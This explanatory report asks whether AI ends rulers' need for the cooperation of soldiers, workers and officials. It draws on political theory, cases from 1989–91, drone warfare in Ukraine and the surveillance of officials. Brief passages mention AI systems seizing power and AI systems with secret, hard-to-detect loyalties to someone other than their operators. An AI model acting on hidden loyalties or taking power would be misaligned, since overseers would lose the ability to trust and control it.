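# Does AI Break the Historical Link Between Technology and Political Power?

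## The claim and the historical pattern behind it

Political power depends on other people carrying out decisions. No king, party or elected government has ever done a state's fighting, farming, building and record-keeping by itself. Soldiers, workers and officials did that work, which this report calls *cooperation*. Without it, a ruler's orders have no effect. *Refusal* means withholding cooperation, and includes disobeying, striking, delaying, leaking and changing sides. Because rulers could lose something through refusal, the people who might refuse have had influence over them, even where those people had no vote. This influence is called *leverage*.

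Some researchers now argue that artificial intelligence (AI) could end this arrangement. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and rulers went on needing people, though often different ones. AI might take over the tasks of the soldier, the worker and the official within the same short period. The argument has four premises:

1. Rulers have needed the cooperation of large numbers of people in order to fight, to produce and to administer.
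2. That need gave people leverage, because refusal on a large scale would cost a ruler dearly.
3. AI could replace human cooperation in fighting, production and administration together.
4. The replacement could come before institutions or opponents adapt to it.

If all four claims hold, most people would lose the leverage their work gave them, and rulers would have one less reason to consider their interests. The claims about need and leverage concern the past, and a historian could in principle disprove them, for instance by finding that rulers made concessions mostly because of religious conviction, law or foreign pressure, regardless of the consequences of refusing. The claims about AI are forecasts, and the dispute is about how much machines will do and how soon.

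80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, summarises the whole argument in its profile *Extreme power concentration*. Water mills took over the grinding of grain, printing presses replaced scribes, and the spinning jenny replaced hand spinners. Some of these changes shifted power (the press helped city merchants at the expense of the church), but each affected one kind of labour. 80,000 Hours argues that AI is different because it could automate many kinds at once. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. Leaders of projects on that scale have had to persuade that many people that the work is at least acceptable, and a workforce of AI systems would remove that need. Nobody knows how soon this could happen. In a survey the profile cites, conducted before the current systems existed, AI researchers gave even odds of AI being able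 to do all human *tasks* by 2047, but of it automating all human *occupations* only by 2116. The 69-year gap between the answers to two such similar questions suggests that the estimates are unreliable.

### Power as other people's obedience

The historical half of the argument is old. Around 1550, Étienne de La Boétie, a French law student who later became a judge, asked in *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* why a million people serve one man who has no power except what they give him. He argued that a tyrant has two eyes and two hands like everyone else, so his subjects must supply the eyes that spy on them and the arms that beat them. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to attack such a ruler: "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed." For four centuries, rulers could get those eyes and arms only from people, but cameras, software and armed drones may now provide them too.

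The essay also gives a less flattering picture of the people. La Boétie wrote that five or six men have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under the six, and six thousand under the six hundred, until perhaps millions support the tyrant because each gets something from it. In this account, cooperation depends on a chain of people who benefit, and those nearest the ruler are both the most important to him and the most dangerous. La Boétie reckoned that more Roman emperors were killed by their own archers than escaped danger with their guards' help. A ruler who knows this faces what political scientists call the *loyalty-competence trade-off*, because able subordinates could betray him and loyal ones may serve him badly.

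Two centuries later the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, because they outnumber their rulers, so rulers can depend only on opinion. By opinion he meant people's belief that the government serves the general advantage, that these rulers have a right to rule, and that property belongs to those who hold it. Without such beliefs, fear does not get a tyrant far, because his own physical strength is limited and people fear him chiefly because they expect others to obey him. Hume then made an exception that is important for AI. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his mamelukes (a corps of slave-soldiers) or his praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion".

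Hume's argument depends on people being nearly equal in physical strength. In another essay, *Of the Original Contract*, he wrote that because of this near-equality, only their own consent could at first have brought people under anyone's authority. A weapon that gives one person the force of thousands, without having to persuade thousands of people, removes that near-equality, so his conclusion about opinion no longer follows.

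In the twentieth century the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned the idea into a method of resistance. *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle* (Sharp, 1990) traces a ruler's power to six sources: authority, the number of people who help, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. All six depend on other people's cooperation, even punishment, because somebody has to inflict it. Workers can therefore halt the economy, officials can decline to carry out instructions, and soldiers and police can grow lax or mutiny. For this to work, Sharp argued, refusal has to be widespread and continue under repression. People also need organisations through which to act together, because a united ruling minority can deal with isolated individuals one at a time.

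Sharp also gave a rough rule that refusal thwarts a ruler in proportion to the number of people who disobey, the number of institutions that stop cooperating, and the degree to which the ruler depends on them. Most writing on protest concerns the numbers, but the AI argument is about dependence. If dependence falls towards zero, even a general strike with perfect turnout achieves little. Sharp also assumed that the more extensive and detailed a ruler's control becomes, the more human help it requires. That was a fair description of the police states he had in mind, but with automated surveillance, more control could require less human help.

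Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that the theory divides society into rulers and consenting subjects, which leaves out the structures that make refusal hard. If a factory's employees walk out and try to start production elsewhere, for example, the new site belongs to another owner, the police evict them, and the old firm hires replacements. In a bureaucracy, nearly everybody is both a superior and a subordinate, so it is unclear who is supposed to be refusing whom. Martin added that people's ability to withdraw support depends partly on technology. A community that can feed and shelter itself can hold out longer, and telephones help resisters more than television does. These objections weaken La Boétie's hope that people need only decide to stop serving, but they are compatible with a more modest premise about leverage. The need for cooperation gives people potential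 leverage, and much else determines whether they can use it.

### Whose support keeps a ruler in office

Selectorate theory describes the same dependence from the ruler's side. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) represents any political system by the sizes of two groups. The *selectorate*, of size S, is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, such as voters in a democracy or people in a one-party state whose party or military rank lets them install and remove leaders. The *winning coalition*, of size W, is the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power.

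In each round of their model, the leader has a stock of resources, R. She picks her coalition, spends some of R on public goods that benefit everybody and some on private rewards for coalition members, and keeps the rest. A challenger then makes a rival offer. He replaces her only if fewer than W members of her coalition stay with her and he has at least W supporters of his own. Suppose R is $1,000, and spending all of it on a public good would be worth $20 to each person in the country. A leader who needs ten supporters can offer each of them $100 instead, which they will prefer. A leader who needs a hundred can offer only $10 each, so her supporters would rather have the public good. Each share is $1,000/W, so the two offers are worth the same when W is fifty. Above that, the leader gains more support by spending on the public good.

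When the number of places in the coalition is fixed, a larger selectorate makes supporters more loyal, because a supporter who defects is less likely to be kept on once the challenger takes office. His chance of a place is W/S. With ten places, it falls from one in ten to one in a thousand as the selectorate grows from 100 to 10,000. Supporters therefore stay loyal for smaller rewards, and the leader keeps more.

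In the basic model, R arrives at the start of each round and nobody has to produce it, so Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are describing the leverage of people who can remove a leader. La Boétie and Sharp were also concerned with people who carry out a leader's orders. AI could affect both groups, because machines that guard a leader might lower W and machines that do the work would supply R without a workforce. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critical assessment of the theory, questions how useful its two central concepts are in autocracies where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or do not matter. If no rule settles who may choose the leader, nobody can count W with much confidence. The theory is better at predicting the direction of a change (a smaller coalition, more private rewards) than its size.

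### The strong claim and the weak claim

*Substitution* means replacing human cooperation with machines, so that the work still gets done when people refuse to do it. The strong claim is that substitution makes mass cooperation unnecessary. The weak claim is that a ruler will need fewer and different people, perhaps chip makers, engineers and data-centre operators instead of conscripts and clerks. The *remaining dependence* is the people and suppliers the ruler still needs after substitution.

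80,000 Hours makes the strong claim that if machines do all economic and military work, people will have no valuable labour to withhold and no force to exert, so strikes and uprisings will lose their power. The weak claim requires much less than full automation and has many precedents, including Hume's sultan, who ruled his harmless subjects with the help of his mamelukes, and any dictator who depends on a coalition of ten. The strong claim has no precedent, because every ruler in history has needed somebody.

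The difference between the weak and strong claims might hardly matter at first to a citizen outside the remaining few, since her refusal to cooperate would do the ruler little harm in either case. But it would affect how long the regime lasts. Under the weak claim, a ruler has to keep paying a small coalition that can quarrel, defect or back a rival, as the Roman guards did. Even that check would be gone if the strong claim were true.

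The *rentier state*, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil and taxes its population little, is a partial precedent. Its ruler can do without much of the population's work but still needs its soldiers and officials. 80,000 Hours describes a similar mechanism for democracies, where governments now have a financial motive to keep people healthy and content because such people work productively and pay taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that motive might disappear even while elections continued.

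Both claims are about people using AI that obeys them. The risk that AI systems pursue their own aims and take power is separate, although 80,000 Hours notes that a would-be autocrat who distrusts his AI may be less willing to rely on it. Shifts of power between states are also a separate issue, because a country could use AI to overtake its rivals while its government depended on its own citizens as much as ever. Foreign rivalry is relevant to the argument when it changes what a ruler needs at home, for example by forcing him to raise an army.

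Among the proponents, Tom Davidson and colleagues focus on a small group using AI to seize a state, while Jan Kulveit and colleagues focus on a gradual loss of influence without a seizure. Seva Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier discuss officials. Of the sceptics, Martin disputes how far consent explains power, an objection he made long before the current debate about AI. 80,000 Hours also gives several reasons its own forecast may be wrong: AI's abilities may level off, ordinary regulation may be enough to spread the gains, and competition between companies may make capable systems widely available.

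### What would make a historical lesson carry over

Much of that disagreement is about timing, and the history of earlier technologies is the obvious guide. Both *incumbents* (those who hold power) and *challengers* (those who contest it from below or outside) have taken up new tools before. The *adaptation lag* is the time between one side's first effective use of a tool and the other side's effective answer. *Exclusive control* is the period in which one state or group has a technology and its rivals do not. An *open-weight model*, an AI model whose files are published so that anyone with enough computing power can run it privately, would tend to shorten that period. AI may also be a *general-purpose technology*, one that spreads across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. It is often compared with electricity, which was one.

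Such comparisons can support almost any conclusion. A stricter test is whether the mechanism that produced a historical result would still operate with AI. If it would, the lesson *carries over*. For example, officials have often blunted a ruler's orders by working slowly, which works because the orders have to pass through people who can stall. That lesson no longer applies if software executes an order from start to finish, but it does if an official still has to approve, correct or maintain the software, though perhaps with fewer officials who each hold more leverage. Hume's remark that people obey partly because they expect others to obey would still apply after almost any change in technology. The test applies equally to alarming and comforting precedents. We can learn little about AI from oil-rich states, for instance, if their politics came from something other than their rulers' independence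 of the workforce.

Even with the test, history provides only limited evidence. There have been few decisive technologies, and each arrived once, alongside wars, religious movements and population growth that make its effects hard to isolate. Nobody can observe how the sixteenth century would have gone without the printing press, for example. The cases are also not independent, because governments and rebels copied one another.

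Hindsight also biases the choice of examples. To show that tyrants die at the hands of their favourites, La Boétie listed Domitian, Commodus and Caracalla. He did not list Augustus or Septimius Severus, who both took power by force and died of natural causes. Similarly, Martin found that Sharp's examples come largely from regimes that Western readers already regard as oppressive. Most people now agree that the Nazi and Stalinist regimes were oppressive and that people should have refused to obey them. During a conflict, people usually disagree about who the oppressor is and whether to refuse, and that disagreement affects how many of them do.

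The most serious limit of the historical evidence concerns the premise about replacing all three kinds of cooperation together. Every ruler on record needed many people, but none had a machine that could do those people's work, so the record cannot show whether rulers would still need them if they had one.

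## Armies and police that can refuse orders

A ruler depends most on soldiers and police because they compel everyone else to cooperate. A government whose troops obey can arrest strikers and replace officials, but if the troops stop obeying, it soon becomes unable to enforce its other orders.

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski linked this dependence to inequality in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). He called the share of a population under arms the *military participation ratio*, and argued that inequality tends to be lower where the ratio is higher. A ruler who needs most men to fight has to offer them something, and has also armed them, whereas one who relies on a few expensive specialists, such as armoured knights, can leave everybody else with little. Andreski also considered how tightly commanders controlled the ranks, which helps to explain how a despot could run a mass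 army.

Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage tested a related claim in *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012). They used top inheritance-tax rates from 1816 to 2000 to compare countries that mobilised mass armies for war with countries that did not over the same years. Mass mobilisation was strongly associated with higher rates, while extending the vote made little difference. This only partly supports Andreski, because inheritance tax is one of many influences on inequality, and because Scheve and Stasavage attribute the rise to a sense of fairness (if the state conscripts young men, it should conscript wealth too) rather than to fear that soldiers would refuse. Under either explanation, the rich would face less pressure if armies stopped needing millions of people.

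### Why each soldier watches the others

A soldier who hates an order to fire on a crowd may still obey it, because refusing is dangerous unless most of his regiment refuses too. In a simple model, let *b* be how bad firing would be for him, *c* how bad the punishment would be if the refusal failed, and *p* his estimate of the chance that enough others will refuse for it to succeed. The expected punishment for refusing is (1 − *p*) × *c*, so he refuses if that is less than *b*, that is, if *p* is greater than 1 − *b*/*c*. If the punishment is ten times as bad as firing, he has to be more than 90% confident that enough others will refuse. If it is only twice as bad, he has to be more than 50% confident.

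Every soldier in an army can therefore obey even when nearly all of them privately object, and a small piece of news can make the same army stop obeying within hours. Commanders try to keep *p* low by isolating units from one another and from the crowd, and they raise *c* by punishing the first soldier who refuses. Many have brought in troops from distant provinces or hired foreigners, whose *b* is lower because they have no relatives in the crowd. Protesters who talk to soldiers and offer them food are trying to move the same quantities in the opposite direction.

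### Leipzig, Moscow and Beijing

On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig against East Germany's communist government, which had assembled roughly 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen. Some of the militiamen had stayed at home. Three local party secretaries joined the conductor Kurt Masur in a public appeal for calm, and the acting district party chief, Helmut Hackenberg, telephoned Berlin for instructions. He got no clear answer, and the police held back. No large unit mutinied. The local leaders chose not to use force, partly because nobody above them would take responsibility for it. We therefore do not know whether the ranks would have obeyed an order to attack.

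In Moscow, it was officers who refused their orders. On 18 August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB (the security service), confined President Mikhail Gorbachev to his holiday home in Crimea. The next day they sent tanks into the capital. Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier, went to its parliament building and called for resistance. The plotters planned to have Alpha, a KGB commando unit, storm the building, but Alpha's officers refused, and other commanders stalled while they waited to see who would move first. Three civilians died in clashes with armoured vehicles. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out.

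In Beijing, an officer more senior than Alpha's also refused an order. On 18 May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, received an order to bring 15,000 soldiers and 200 to 300 armoured vehicles into the capital within two days, to enforce martial law against the protests around Tiananmen Square. Human Rights in China's *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025) gives a translated record of his court-martial. Xu told his superiors that the protests were a mass political movement, which they should deal with mainly by political means. He said that battle lines are clear in a war, but here good and bad people were mixed together. He added that his superiors had appointed him and could also dismiss him.

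Under pressure, Xu then telephoned the army's political commissar, relayed the order, and said that he would not command the operation himself. He told the court that he thought the unit should carry out the order, but that he was personally unwilling to take part. His lawyer argued in mitigation that declining to act was different from obstructing troops or inciting them to rebel. The refusal failed partly because Xu did not ask his officers to follow him, so none of them had to choose between him and the party.

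The 38th Group Army went in under other commanders. Crowds blocked the first columns in May, but on 3 and 4 June soldiers from several armies fired on protesters and bystanders, killing hundreds of people and by some estimates thousands, according to The New York Times' *The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*. Xu was tried on 17 March 1990, according to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025), which takes the date from the leaked video. The court sentenced him to five years in prison, which *The general who refused to crush Tiananmen's protesters* calls relatively lenient. As evidence of harm, the prosecutor cited foreign news reports of Xu's refusal and leaflets from the square that called him a hero of democracy, according to Human Rights in China's transcript. In the model's terms, the prosecutor was objecting to the effect on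 *p*, since other officers who heard that a general had refused might expect more refusals.

Xu had scruples too, so scruples alone do not explain why the outcomes differed. The Moscow officers could obey an elected president instead, which made refusal look less like mutiny, and the plotters were hesitant. China's leaders had united behind Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader, and decided to use force. They had two weeks to work around one general and many other units to call on. Sharp expected a united leadership to defeat isolated refusals like Xu's.

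Three famous cases are too few to show how often defection matters. *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), by Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, covers 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, expel an occupier or secede. Chenoweth and Stephan recorded whether each campaign succeeded and whether the security forces defected, then used regression to estimate how the two were related. They found that 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. They estimated that a nonviolent campaign was about 46 times as likely to succeed if security forces defected as if they did not.

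That last figure compares odds, so it is less extreme than it sounds. If a campaign without defections had a 20% chance of success (odds of one to four), multiplying the odds by 46 would raise that chance to 92%. The figure probably still overstates the effect of defection, because soldiers also desert governments they already expect to fall. The association is strong evidence that troops' loyalty and rulers' survival go together, but weaker evidence about which comes first.

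### Why machine guns and aircraft did not end refusal

Long before 1989, weapons such as the machine gun let fewer soldiers do more, but their crews could use them for either side. In February 1917 the Russian government had machine guns and a garrison of well over 100,000 men in Petrograd. Soldiers of the Volynsky regiment fired on demonstrators one day, mutinied the next morning and went to get neighbouring regiments to join them. By that evening tens of thousands of soldiers had joined the mutiny, bringing their weapons with them.

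More firepower reduces the number of willing men a ruler needs. At Amritsar in 1919, about fifty riflemen under a British general fired 1,650 rounds into an enclosed crowd and killed at least 379 people, by the official count. When a few dozen obedient soldiers are enough for a massacre, widespread reluctance in the rest of the army offers little protection. Machine guns, which were not used at Amritsar, and then aircraft further reduced the number of men needed, but not to zero.

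Aircraft were a more promising substitute for garrisons. From 1922 Britain's Royal Air Force policed Iraq largely by bombing, because that was cheaper than stationing a large army there. Aircraft could punish a village for withholding taxes, but collecting the taxes still took people on the ground. Pilots were few enough for a government to select them carefully, but they too could refuse orders. In February 2011 two Libyan colonels flew their jets to Malta and said they had refused to bomb protesters as ordered.

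Competition between states also kept armies large, even when weapons let fewer soldiers do the same work. In the First World War both sides had machine guns, so neither could safely shrink its army, and together they mobilised tens of millions of men. A government that faced only its own unarmed citizens would have had no such reason to keep recruiting. This is one way foreign rivalry has protected the leverage of ordinary people, and it will still hold with AI as long as a state with robots and soldiers can defeat a state with robots alone.

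### What machines do in Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine is the best current evidence about how far machines can take over fighting. Kyiv Independent's *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January* (2026) reports that Ukraine's General Staff counted 46,230 Russian soldiers killed or irrecoverably wounded in September 2026, and attributed 32,739 of them, about 70%, to drones. Ukrainian units film each hit and earn points that they exchange for more drones and other equipment. The video makes it harder to invent hits, but the points still give units a reason to claim as many as they can. Lidovky.cz's *Bezprecedentní krveprolití* (2026) reports that NATO sources also attribute most battlefield injuries to drones.

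Drones do most of the killing, but they have not made soldiers less necessary. According to the same NATO sources, in 2026 Russia lost 455,000 soldiers killed or wounded and recruited about 415,000, many of them attracted by cash. A state that pays hundreds of thousands of people a year to enlist still depends on them, and they have some leverage over their pay.

On the ground, unmanned vehicles are spreading fastest in supply. Drones have made a belt some 20 kilometres deep too dangerous for ordinary trucks, so Ukrainian brigades now send in small unmanned vehicles instead. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that these vehicles completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, and that the vast majority were simple supply runs. In one brigade, supply and evacuation make up about 95% of tasks and combat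 2%, according to Bidochko's *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (2026).

There are exceptions. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced in April 2026 that aerial drones and ground robots had captured a Russian position without infantry, and in early May National Guard troops near Kupiansk cleared another the same way. *Ukraine Ground Robots Build Operational Endurance as Mission Count Surges* (News Anyway, 2026) describes both operations and mentions several reports of Russian soldiers surrendering to robots.

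Machines can take a position more easily than they can hold it. In Украина.ру's *Роботы не заменят пехоту* (2026) ("Robots will not replace infantry"), the commentator Aleksei Ramm argues that even if a robot drives onto a Russian position, it cannot dig in there, so the outcome isn't settled until infantry arrive. Ramm was speaking to a Russian state outlet that wants Ukraine's robots to fail, but some analysts who admire the robots agree with him about infantry. Ryan (2026) thinks robots are transforming land combat, yet he opens *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* with a quotation that begins "Infantry wins wars". By contrast, Livingstone (2026), in *'We don't have infantry'*, describes a Ukrainian front line that machines increasingly hold. Srugim's *צבא של רובוטים* (2026), an Israeli report, says Ukrainian defence officials expect unmanned systems to replace up to a third of the infantry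 at some future date, which would still leave at least two-thirds in place.

The machines also don't last long. In *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (Mukhina, 2026), a commander says that his robots near Kupiansk used to survive 12 to 15 missions and now last three or four, because of mines and attack drones. If that were true along the whole front, October's missions would have used up roughly 9,000 robots, or more than 100,000 a year at the same pace. Zelensky's production target for 2026 is 50,000. Kupiansk is an unusually dangerous sector, so the real losses are probably lower, but Srugim gives a figure of similar magnitude. It reports that robots would have to number 150,000 to 200,000 a year to take over most front-line supply, and Ukraine's defence minister wants them to do all of it.

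When robots run short, people go back to the dangerous work. Ukraine claims that it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 and that Russia has had to put soldiers and armoured vehicles back on supply runs. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) also reports the General Staff's tally of 3,213 since 2022, which is hard to reconcile with that claim. Weather can have a similar effect. When Russian troops attacked in fog on 13 November, Ukraine's drone forces hit 437 soldiers, down from 688 the day before (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit*).

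Nobody has published a reliable average for how many people it takes to run a military drone or robot. An aircraft with no pilot aboard can still need many people. In 2011 the US Air Force said that it took 168 people to keep one Predator, a large remotely piloted aircraft, in the air for 24 hours, and fewer than 100 to fly a mission with an F-16, a crewed fighter. The small drones common in Ukraine need only a pilot and a few others, who navigate, fit the explosives and launch. Other people repair the drones, charge batteries and change radio equipment when the enemy jams it. A Ukrainian commander of robots told News Anyway that robots let fewer soldiers coordinate work that used to take more, but that people must keep making the decisions.

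### Remote control and autonomy

Most of these machines are steered remotely by a person watching a video feed. An autonomous weapon would choose and attack its targets without further human approval. Some drones fall in between, flying the last stretch by themselves after a pilot has picked the target. Reports on "robot warfare" often don't distinguish between these types, although the differences greatly affect whether soldiers can refuse orders. Remote control takes the soldier out of danger but leaves the decision with him, so he can still refuse.

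Refusing may still become harder. Soldiers who do not want to kill have often fired high or arrived late, and their officers could not easily tell. But a drone pilot's screen can be recorded, and Ukraine already stores video of its hits to award points. A government that used such a system against its own citizens could see which pilots were missing on purpose. Pilots would then lose the option of refusing quietly, which mostly goes unpunished, and would have to refuse openly and face the punishment *c*. Distance might also make killing less distressing and so lower *b*.

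Full autonomy would go further, because whether a machine follows orders does not depend on what other units are likely to do. The only people left would be those who give the machines orders and keep them running. Such a small group could agree to refuse more easily than an army could, and each member's refusal would do more damage. But a ruler can also vet, pay and watch a few hundred people far more easily than a few hundred thousand.

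### Amodei's drone army and Lian's last mile

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that this group could become very small. In his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, dated 26 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), he argues that autocrats today are limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and there are things most people will not do. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones that could defeat any army and follow every citizen. His main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'", so that a handful of people could run such a force without anyone else's cooperation. In March he said that soldiers can question an unlawful order, but a single leader could in theory control 10 million drones (Business Today, 2026).

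Amodei argues that much more capable AI could make such an army possible, and he acknowledges that drone warfare in Ukraine is not yet fully autonomous. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, critics including the AI researcher Yann LeCun accuse Anthropic of exaggerating risks to obtain rules that would hurt its competitors. That accusation is a reason to check his forecasts carefully, but it does not rebut his point about refusal. Amodei doubts that people could protect themselves by building their own drones, because defences would work only with comparably powerful AI, which ordinary citizens would not have. He suggests giving branches of government other than the executive a part in overseeing autonomous weapons, which would in effect restore by law some of the human checks that the technology removes.

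Jason Lian, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (2026) that AI lets autocrats see far more than before, but that they still need people to coerce those whom the software identifies, and these enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey.

More surveillance could even increase the work for police. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an earlier article that Lian co-wrote, points out that any system for predicting dissent has to trade missed opponents against false alarms. Suppose a system covers ten million people and wrongly flags one in a hundred. The police then have about 100,000 innocent people to question, and each visit depends on an officer doing the job properly, without taking a bribe or warning a friend.

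Lian is writing about surveillance and Amodei mostly about weapons, so both could be right, but they disagree about whether an armed machine could also do the enforcer's job. No drone in Ukraine can search a flat, question a suspect or take him to prison, and a government that only killed its opponents would lose whatever they know and produce. But the government might not have to arrest many people. A dissident who sees an armed drone above his house every morning may stay indoors. Humans presumably had to take charge of the soldiers who surrendered to robots, but the surrenders suggest that people will obey a machine they believe can kill them. Such threats are more likely to keep people off the streets than to get them to do skilled work well.

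The events of 1989 and 1991 show how much the effect of autonomous weapons would depend on who controls them. In Beijing, they could have attacked the crowds without a willing general. In Leipzig, they might have changed little, because the local leaders were unwilling to give the order. In Moscow, they would have removed Alpha's veto, but two rival authorities were demanding obedience, and someone would have had to decide whose commands the weapons accepted.

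## Officials who can delay, leak and disobey

A soldier who disobeys alone usually goes to prison, but an official can often get away with it because his superiors cannot easily tell deliberate delay from ordinary slowness, or find out who leaked a document to a newspaper. Rulers have therefore had to tolerate a good deal of disobedience from their civil servants, most of it quiet.

Officials refused White House orders both quietly and openly during Richard Nixon's presidency. In September 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the US tax authority, a list of political opponents to investigate. Walters consulted the treasury secretary, who told him to do nothing, and then locked the list in his safe. A congressional inquiry later found no evidence that the tax authority had acted on it. Mark Felt, the second-ranking official at the FBI, was meanwhile leaking details of the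 Watergate investigation to The Washington Post. In October 1973 the attorney general resigned rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating Nixon, and his deputy refused too. Their refusals did not stop the dismissal, because the next official in line carried it out the same evening, but public anger over it helped to force Nixon from office.

Officials slow down even policies they don't object to. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, point out that an executive order often has no real effect until public servants change what they do. They compare the civil service to ballast, because its members are numerous and usually outlast the president. Laws also leave gaps that somebody has to fill by judgement, and in a human bureaucracy thousands of people share that discretion. This protects citizens from unlawful orders, but it also frustrates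 those who voted for a change.

Officials and other insiders also go along with much that they dislike. Many members of Russia's elite had assets, relatives or an education in the West when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, yet only a handful publicly condemned the invasion, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Carnegie attributes this partly to fear and self-interest, and partly to depoliticisation, which had left the elite unable to act politically on its own. Some may have obstructed quietly, but their public silence is a reason not to assume that human officials would stop a ruler.

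### What a ruler pays for loyalty

Rulers who fear betrayal often choose loyal officials over competent ones. Hannah Arendt wrote in *The Origins of Totalitarianism* (1951) that totalitarian rulers replace talented people with "crackpots and fools", whose lack of ability is the best guarantee of their loyalty. Able people have more to offer a rival and better prospects if the ruler falls.

A made-up example shows when a ruler does better with a loyal official than with a more able one. Suppose the able official produces work worth 10 to the ruler but betrays him with probability 0.3, while the loyal one produces 6 and betrays him with probability 0.05. If either betrays him, the ruler gets nothing from the work and suffers further harm *L*. On average, the able official is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3*L*, or 7 − 0.3*L*, and the loyal one is worth 0.95 × 6 − 0.05*L*, or 5.7 − 0.05*L*. The two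 are equal when *L* is 5.2, and above that the ruler prefers the loyal official.

Now add a machine that does work worth 10 and never betrays anyone. It is worth 10 whatever *L* is.

| Cost of betrayal (*L*) | Able official | Loyal official | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 5.2 | 5.44 | 5.44 | 10 |
| 20 | 1 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 50 | −8 | 3.2 | 10 |

An elected minister whose official leaks a memo may face a few days of bad headlines, so *L* is small. For a dictator, betrayal may mean prison or death, so he gains most from the machine and has reason to accept even a bad one. When *L* is 20, a machine whose work is worth only 5 is still a better choice than the loyal official, although it does the job worse. A government with nothing to fear from betrayal would replace its able official only with a machine whose work was worth more than 7. Insecure rulers might therefore automate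 their bureaucracies well before AI can match the people in them.

This result depends mostly on the assumption that the machine never betrays the ruler. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that leaders could make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, but also that AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. If there is a 30% chance that the machine secretly serves somebody else, it is worth no more to the ruler than the able official. It might be worth less, because a ruler who runs copies of one model in every ministry could lose all of them at once, whereas human officials have to find one another and agree to conspire.

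### Watching the officials

Seva Gunitsky, a political scientist, and Bruce Schneier, a security expert, argue in *The AI Autocrat* (2026) that AI lets dictators escape the trade-off either by monitoring their officials more closely or by replacing them. Monitoring keeps the able official and makes him less likely to betray the ruler. In the example with *L* at 20, the ruler would prefer the able official to the loyal one once monitoring had cut the able official's chance of betrayal from 30% to below about 18%. Dictators have always used informants for this, but informants may lie to settle scores or protect friends. Without relying on informants, software can detect that a local official has started to spend more or meet different people.

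AI surveillance would weaken quiet refusal in particular. Suppose an official values stalling an order at 1, because it eases his conscience, and would lose 10 if his superiors caught him. He will stall as long as the chance of being caught is below 10%. If software raises that chance from 5% to 20%, he will stop, even though his opinions and the punishment are the same. Nagawa (2026) argues in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* that civil servants have been able to resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI tools can combine records from previously separate systems, so a leader can identify and punish supposedly disloyal officials in large numbers.

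Nagawa wants democracies to update the laws that protect civil servants. Most of these laws limit the grounds for dismissal, which helps an official who refuses openly and can defend his reasons in court. They do less for an official who resists by working slowly, because a record of his slowness is a ground for dismissal. New limits on how governments combine data about their staff could help him, if courts can still enforce those limits against the leader.

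China has already tried monitoring officials on a modest scale. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies built a system its researchers nicknamed Zero Trust. It was used in 30 counties and cities, in a country whose government had more than 50 million people on its payroll in 2016. It had helped catch 8,721 officials since 2012, according to Chen (2019), *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off*. The system could search more than 150 protected government databases and map an official's relatives and friends. If one of them bought a car, bid for a government contract or suddenly had more savings, the system estimated the chance of corruption and alerted the authorities if it was high enough. It compared sources to detect false data, and could use satellite images to check whether a village had built a road it had been given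 money for.

By February 2019 several of the local governments, including Mayang county and the city of Huaihua in Hunan province, had switched the system off. One researcher told Chen that the governments "may not feel quite comfortable with the new technology". A party official in Ningxiang, one of the few places still using it, said his agency was under enormous pressure. In Xiushui county, some officials questioned whether any law allowed a machine to search sensitive databases. The designers had chosen poor, remote places to avoid large-scale resistance from more powerful bureaucrats, and had little or no hope of extending the system to the whole country.

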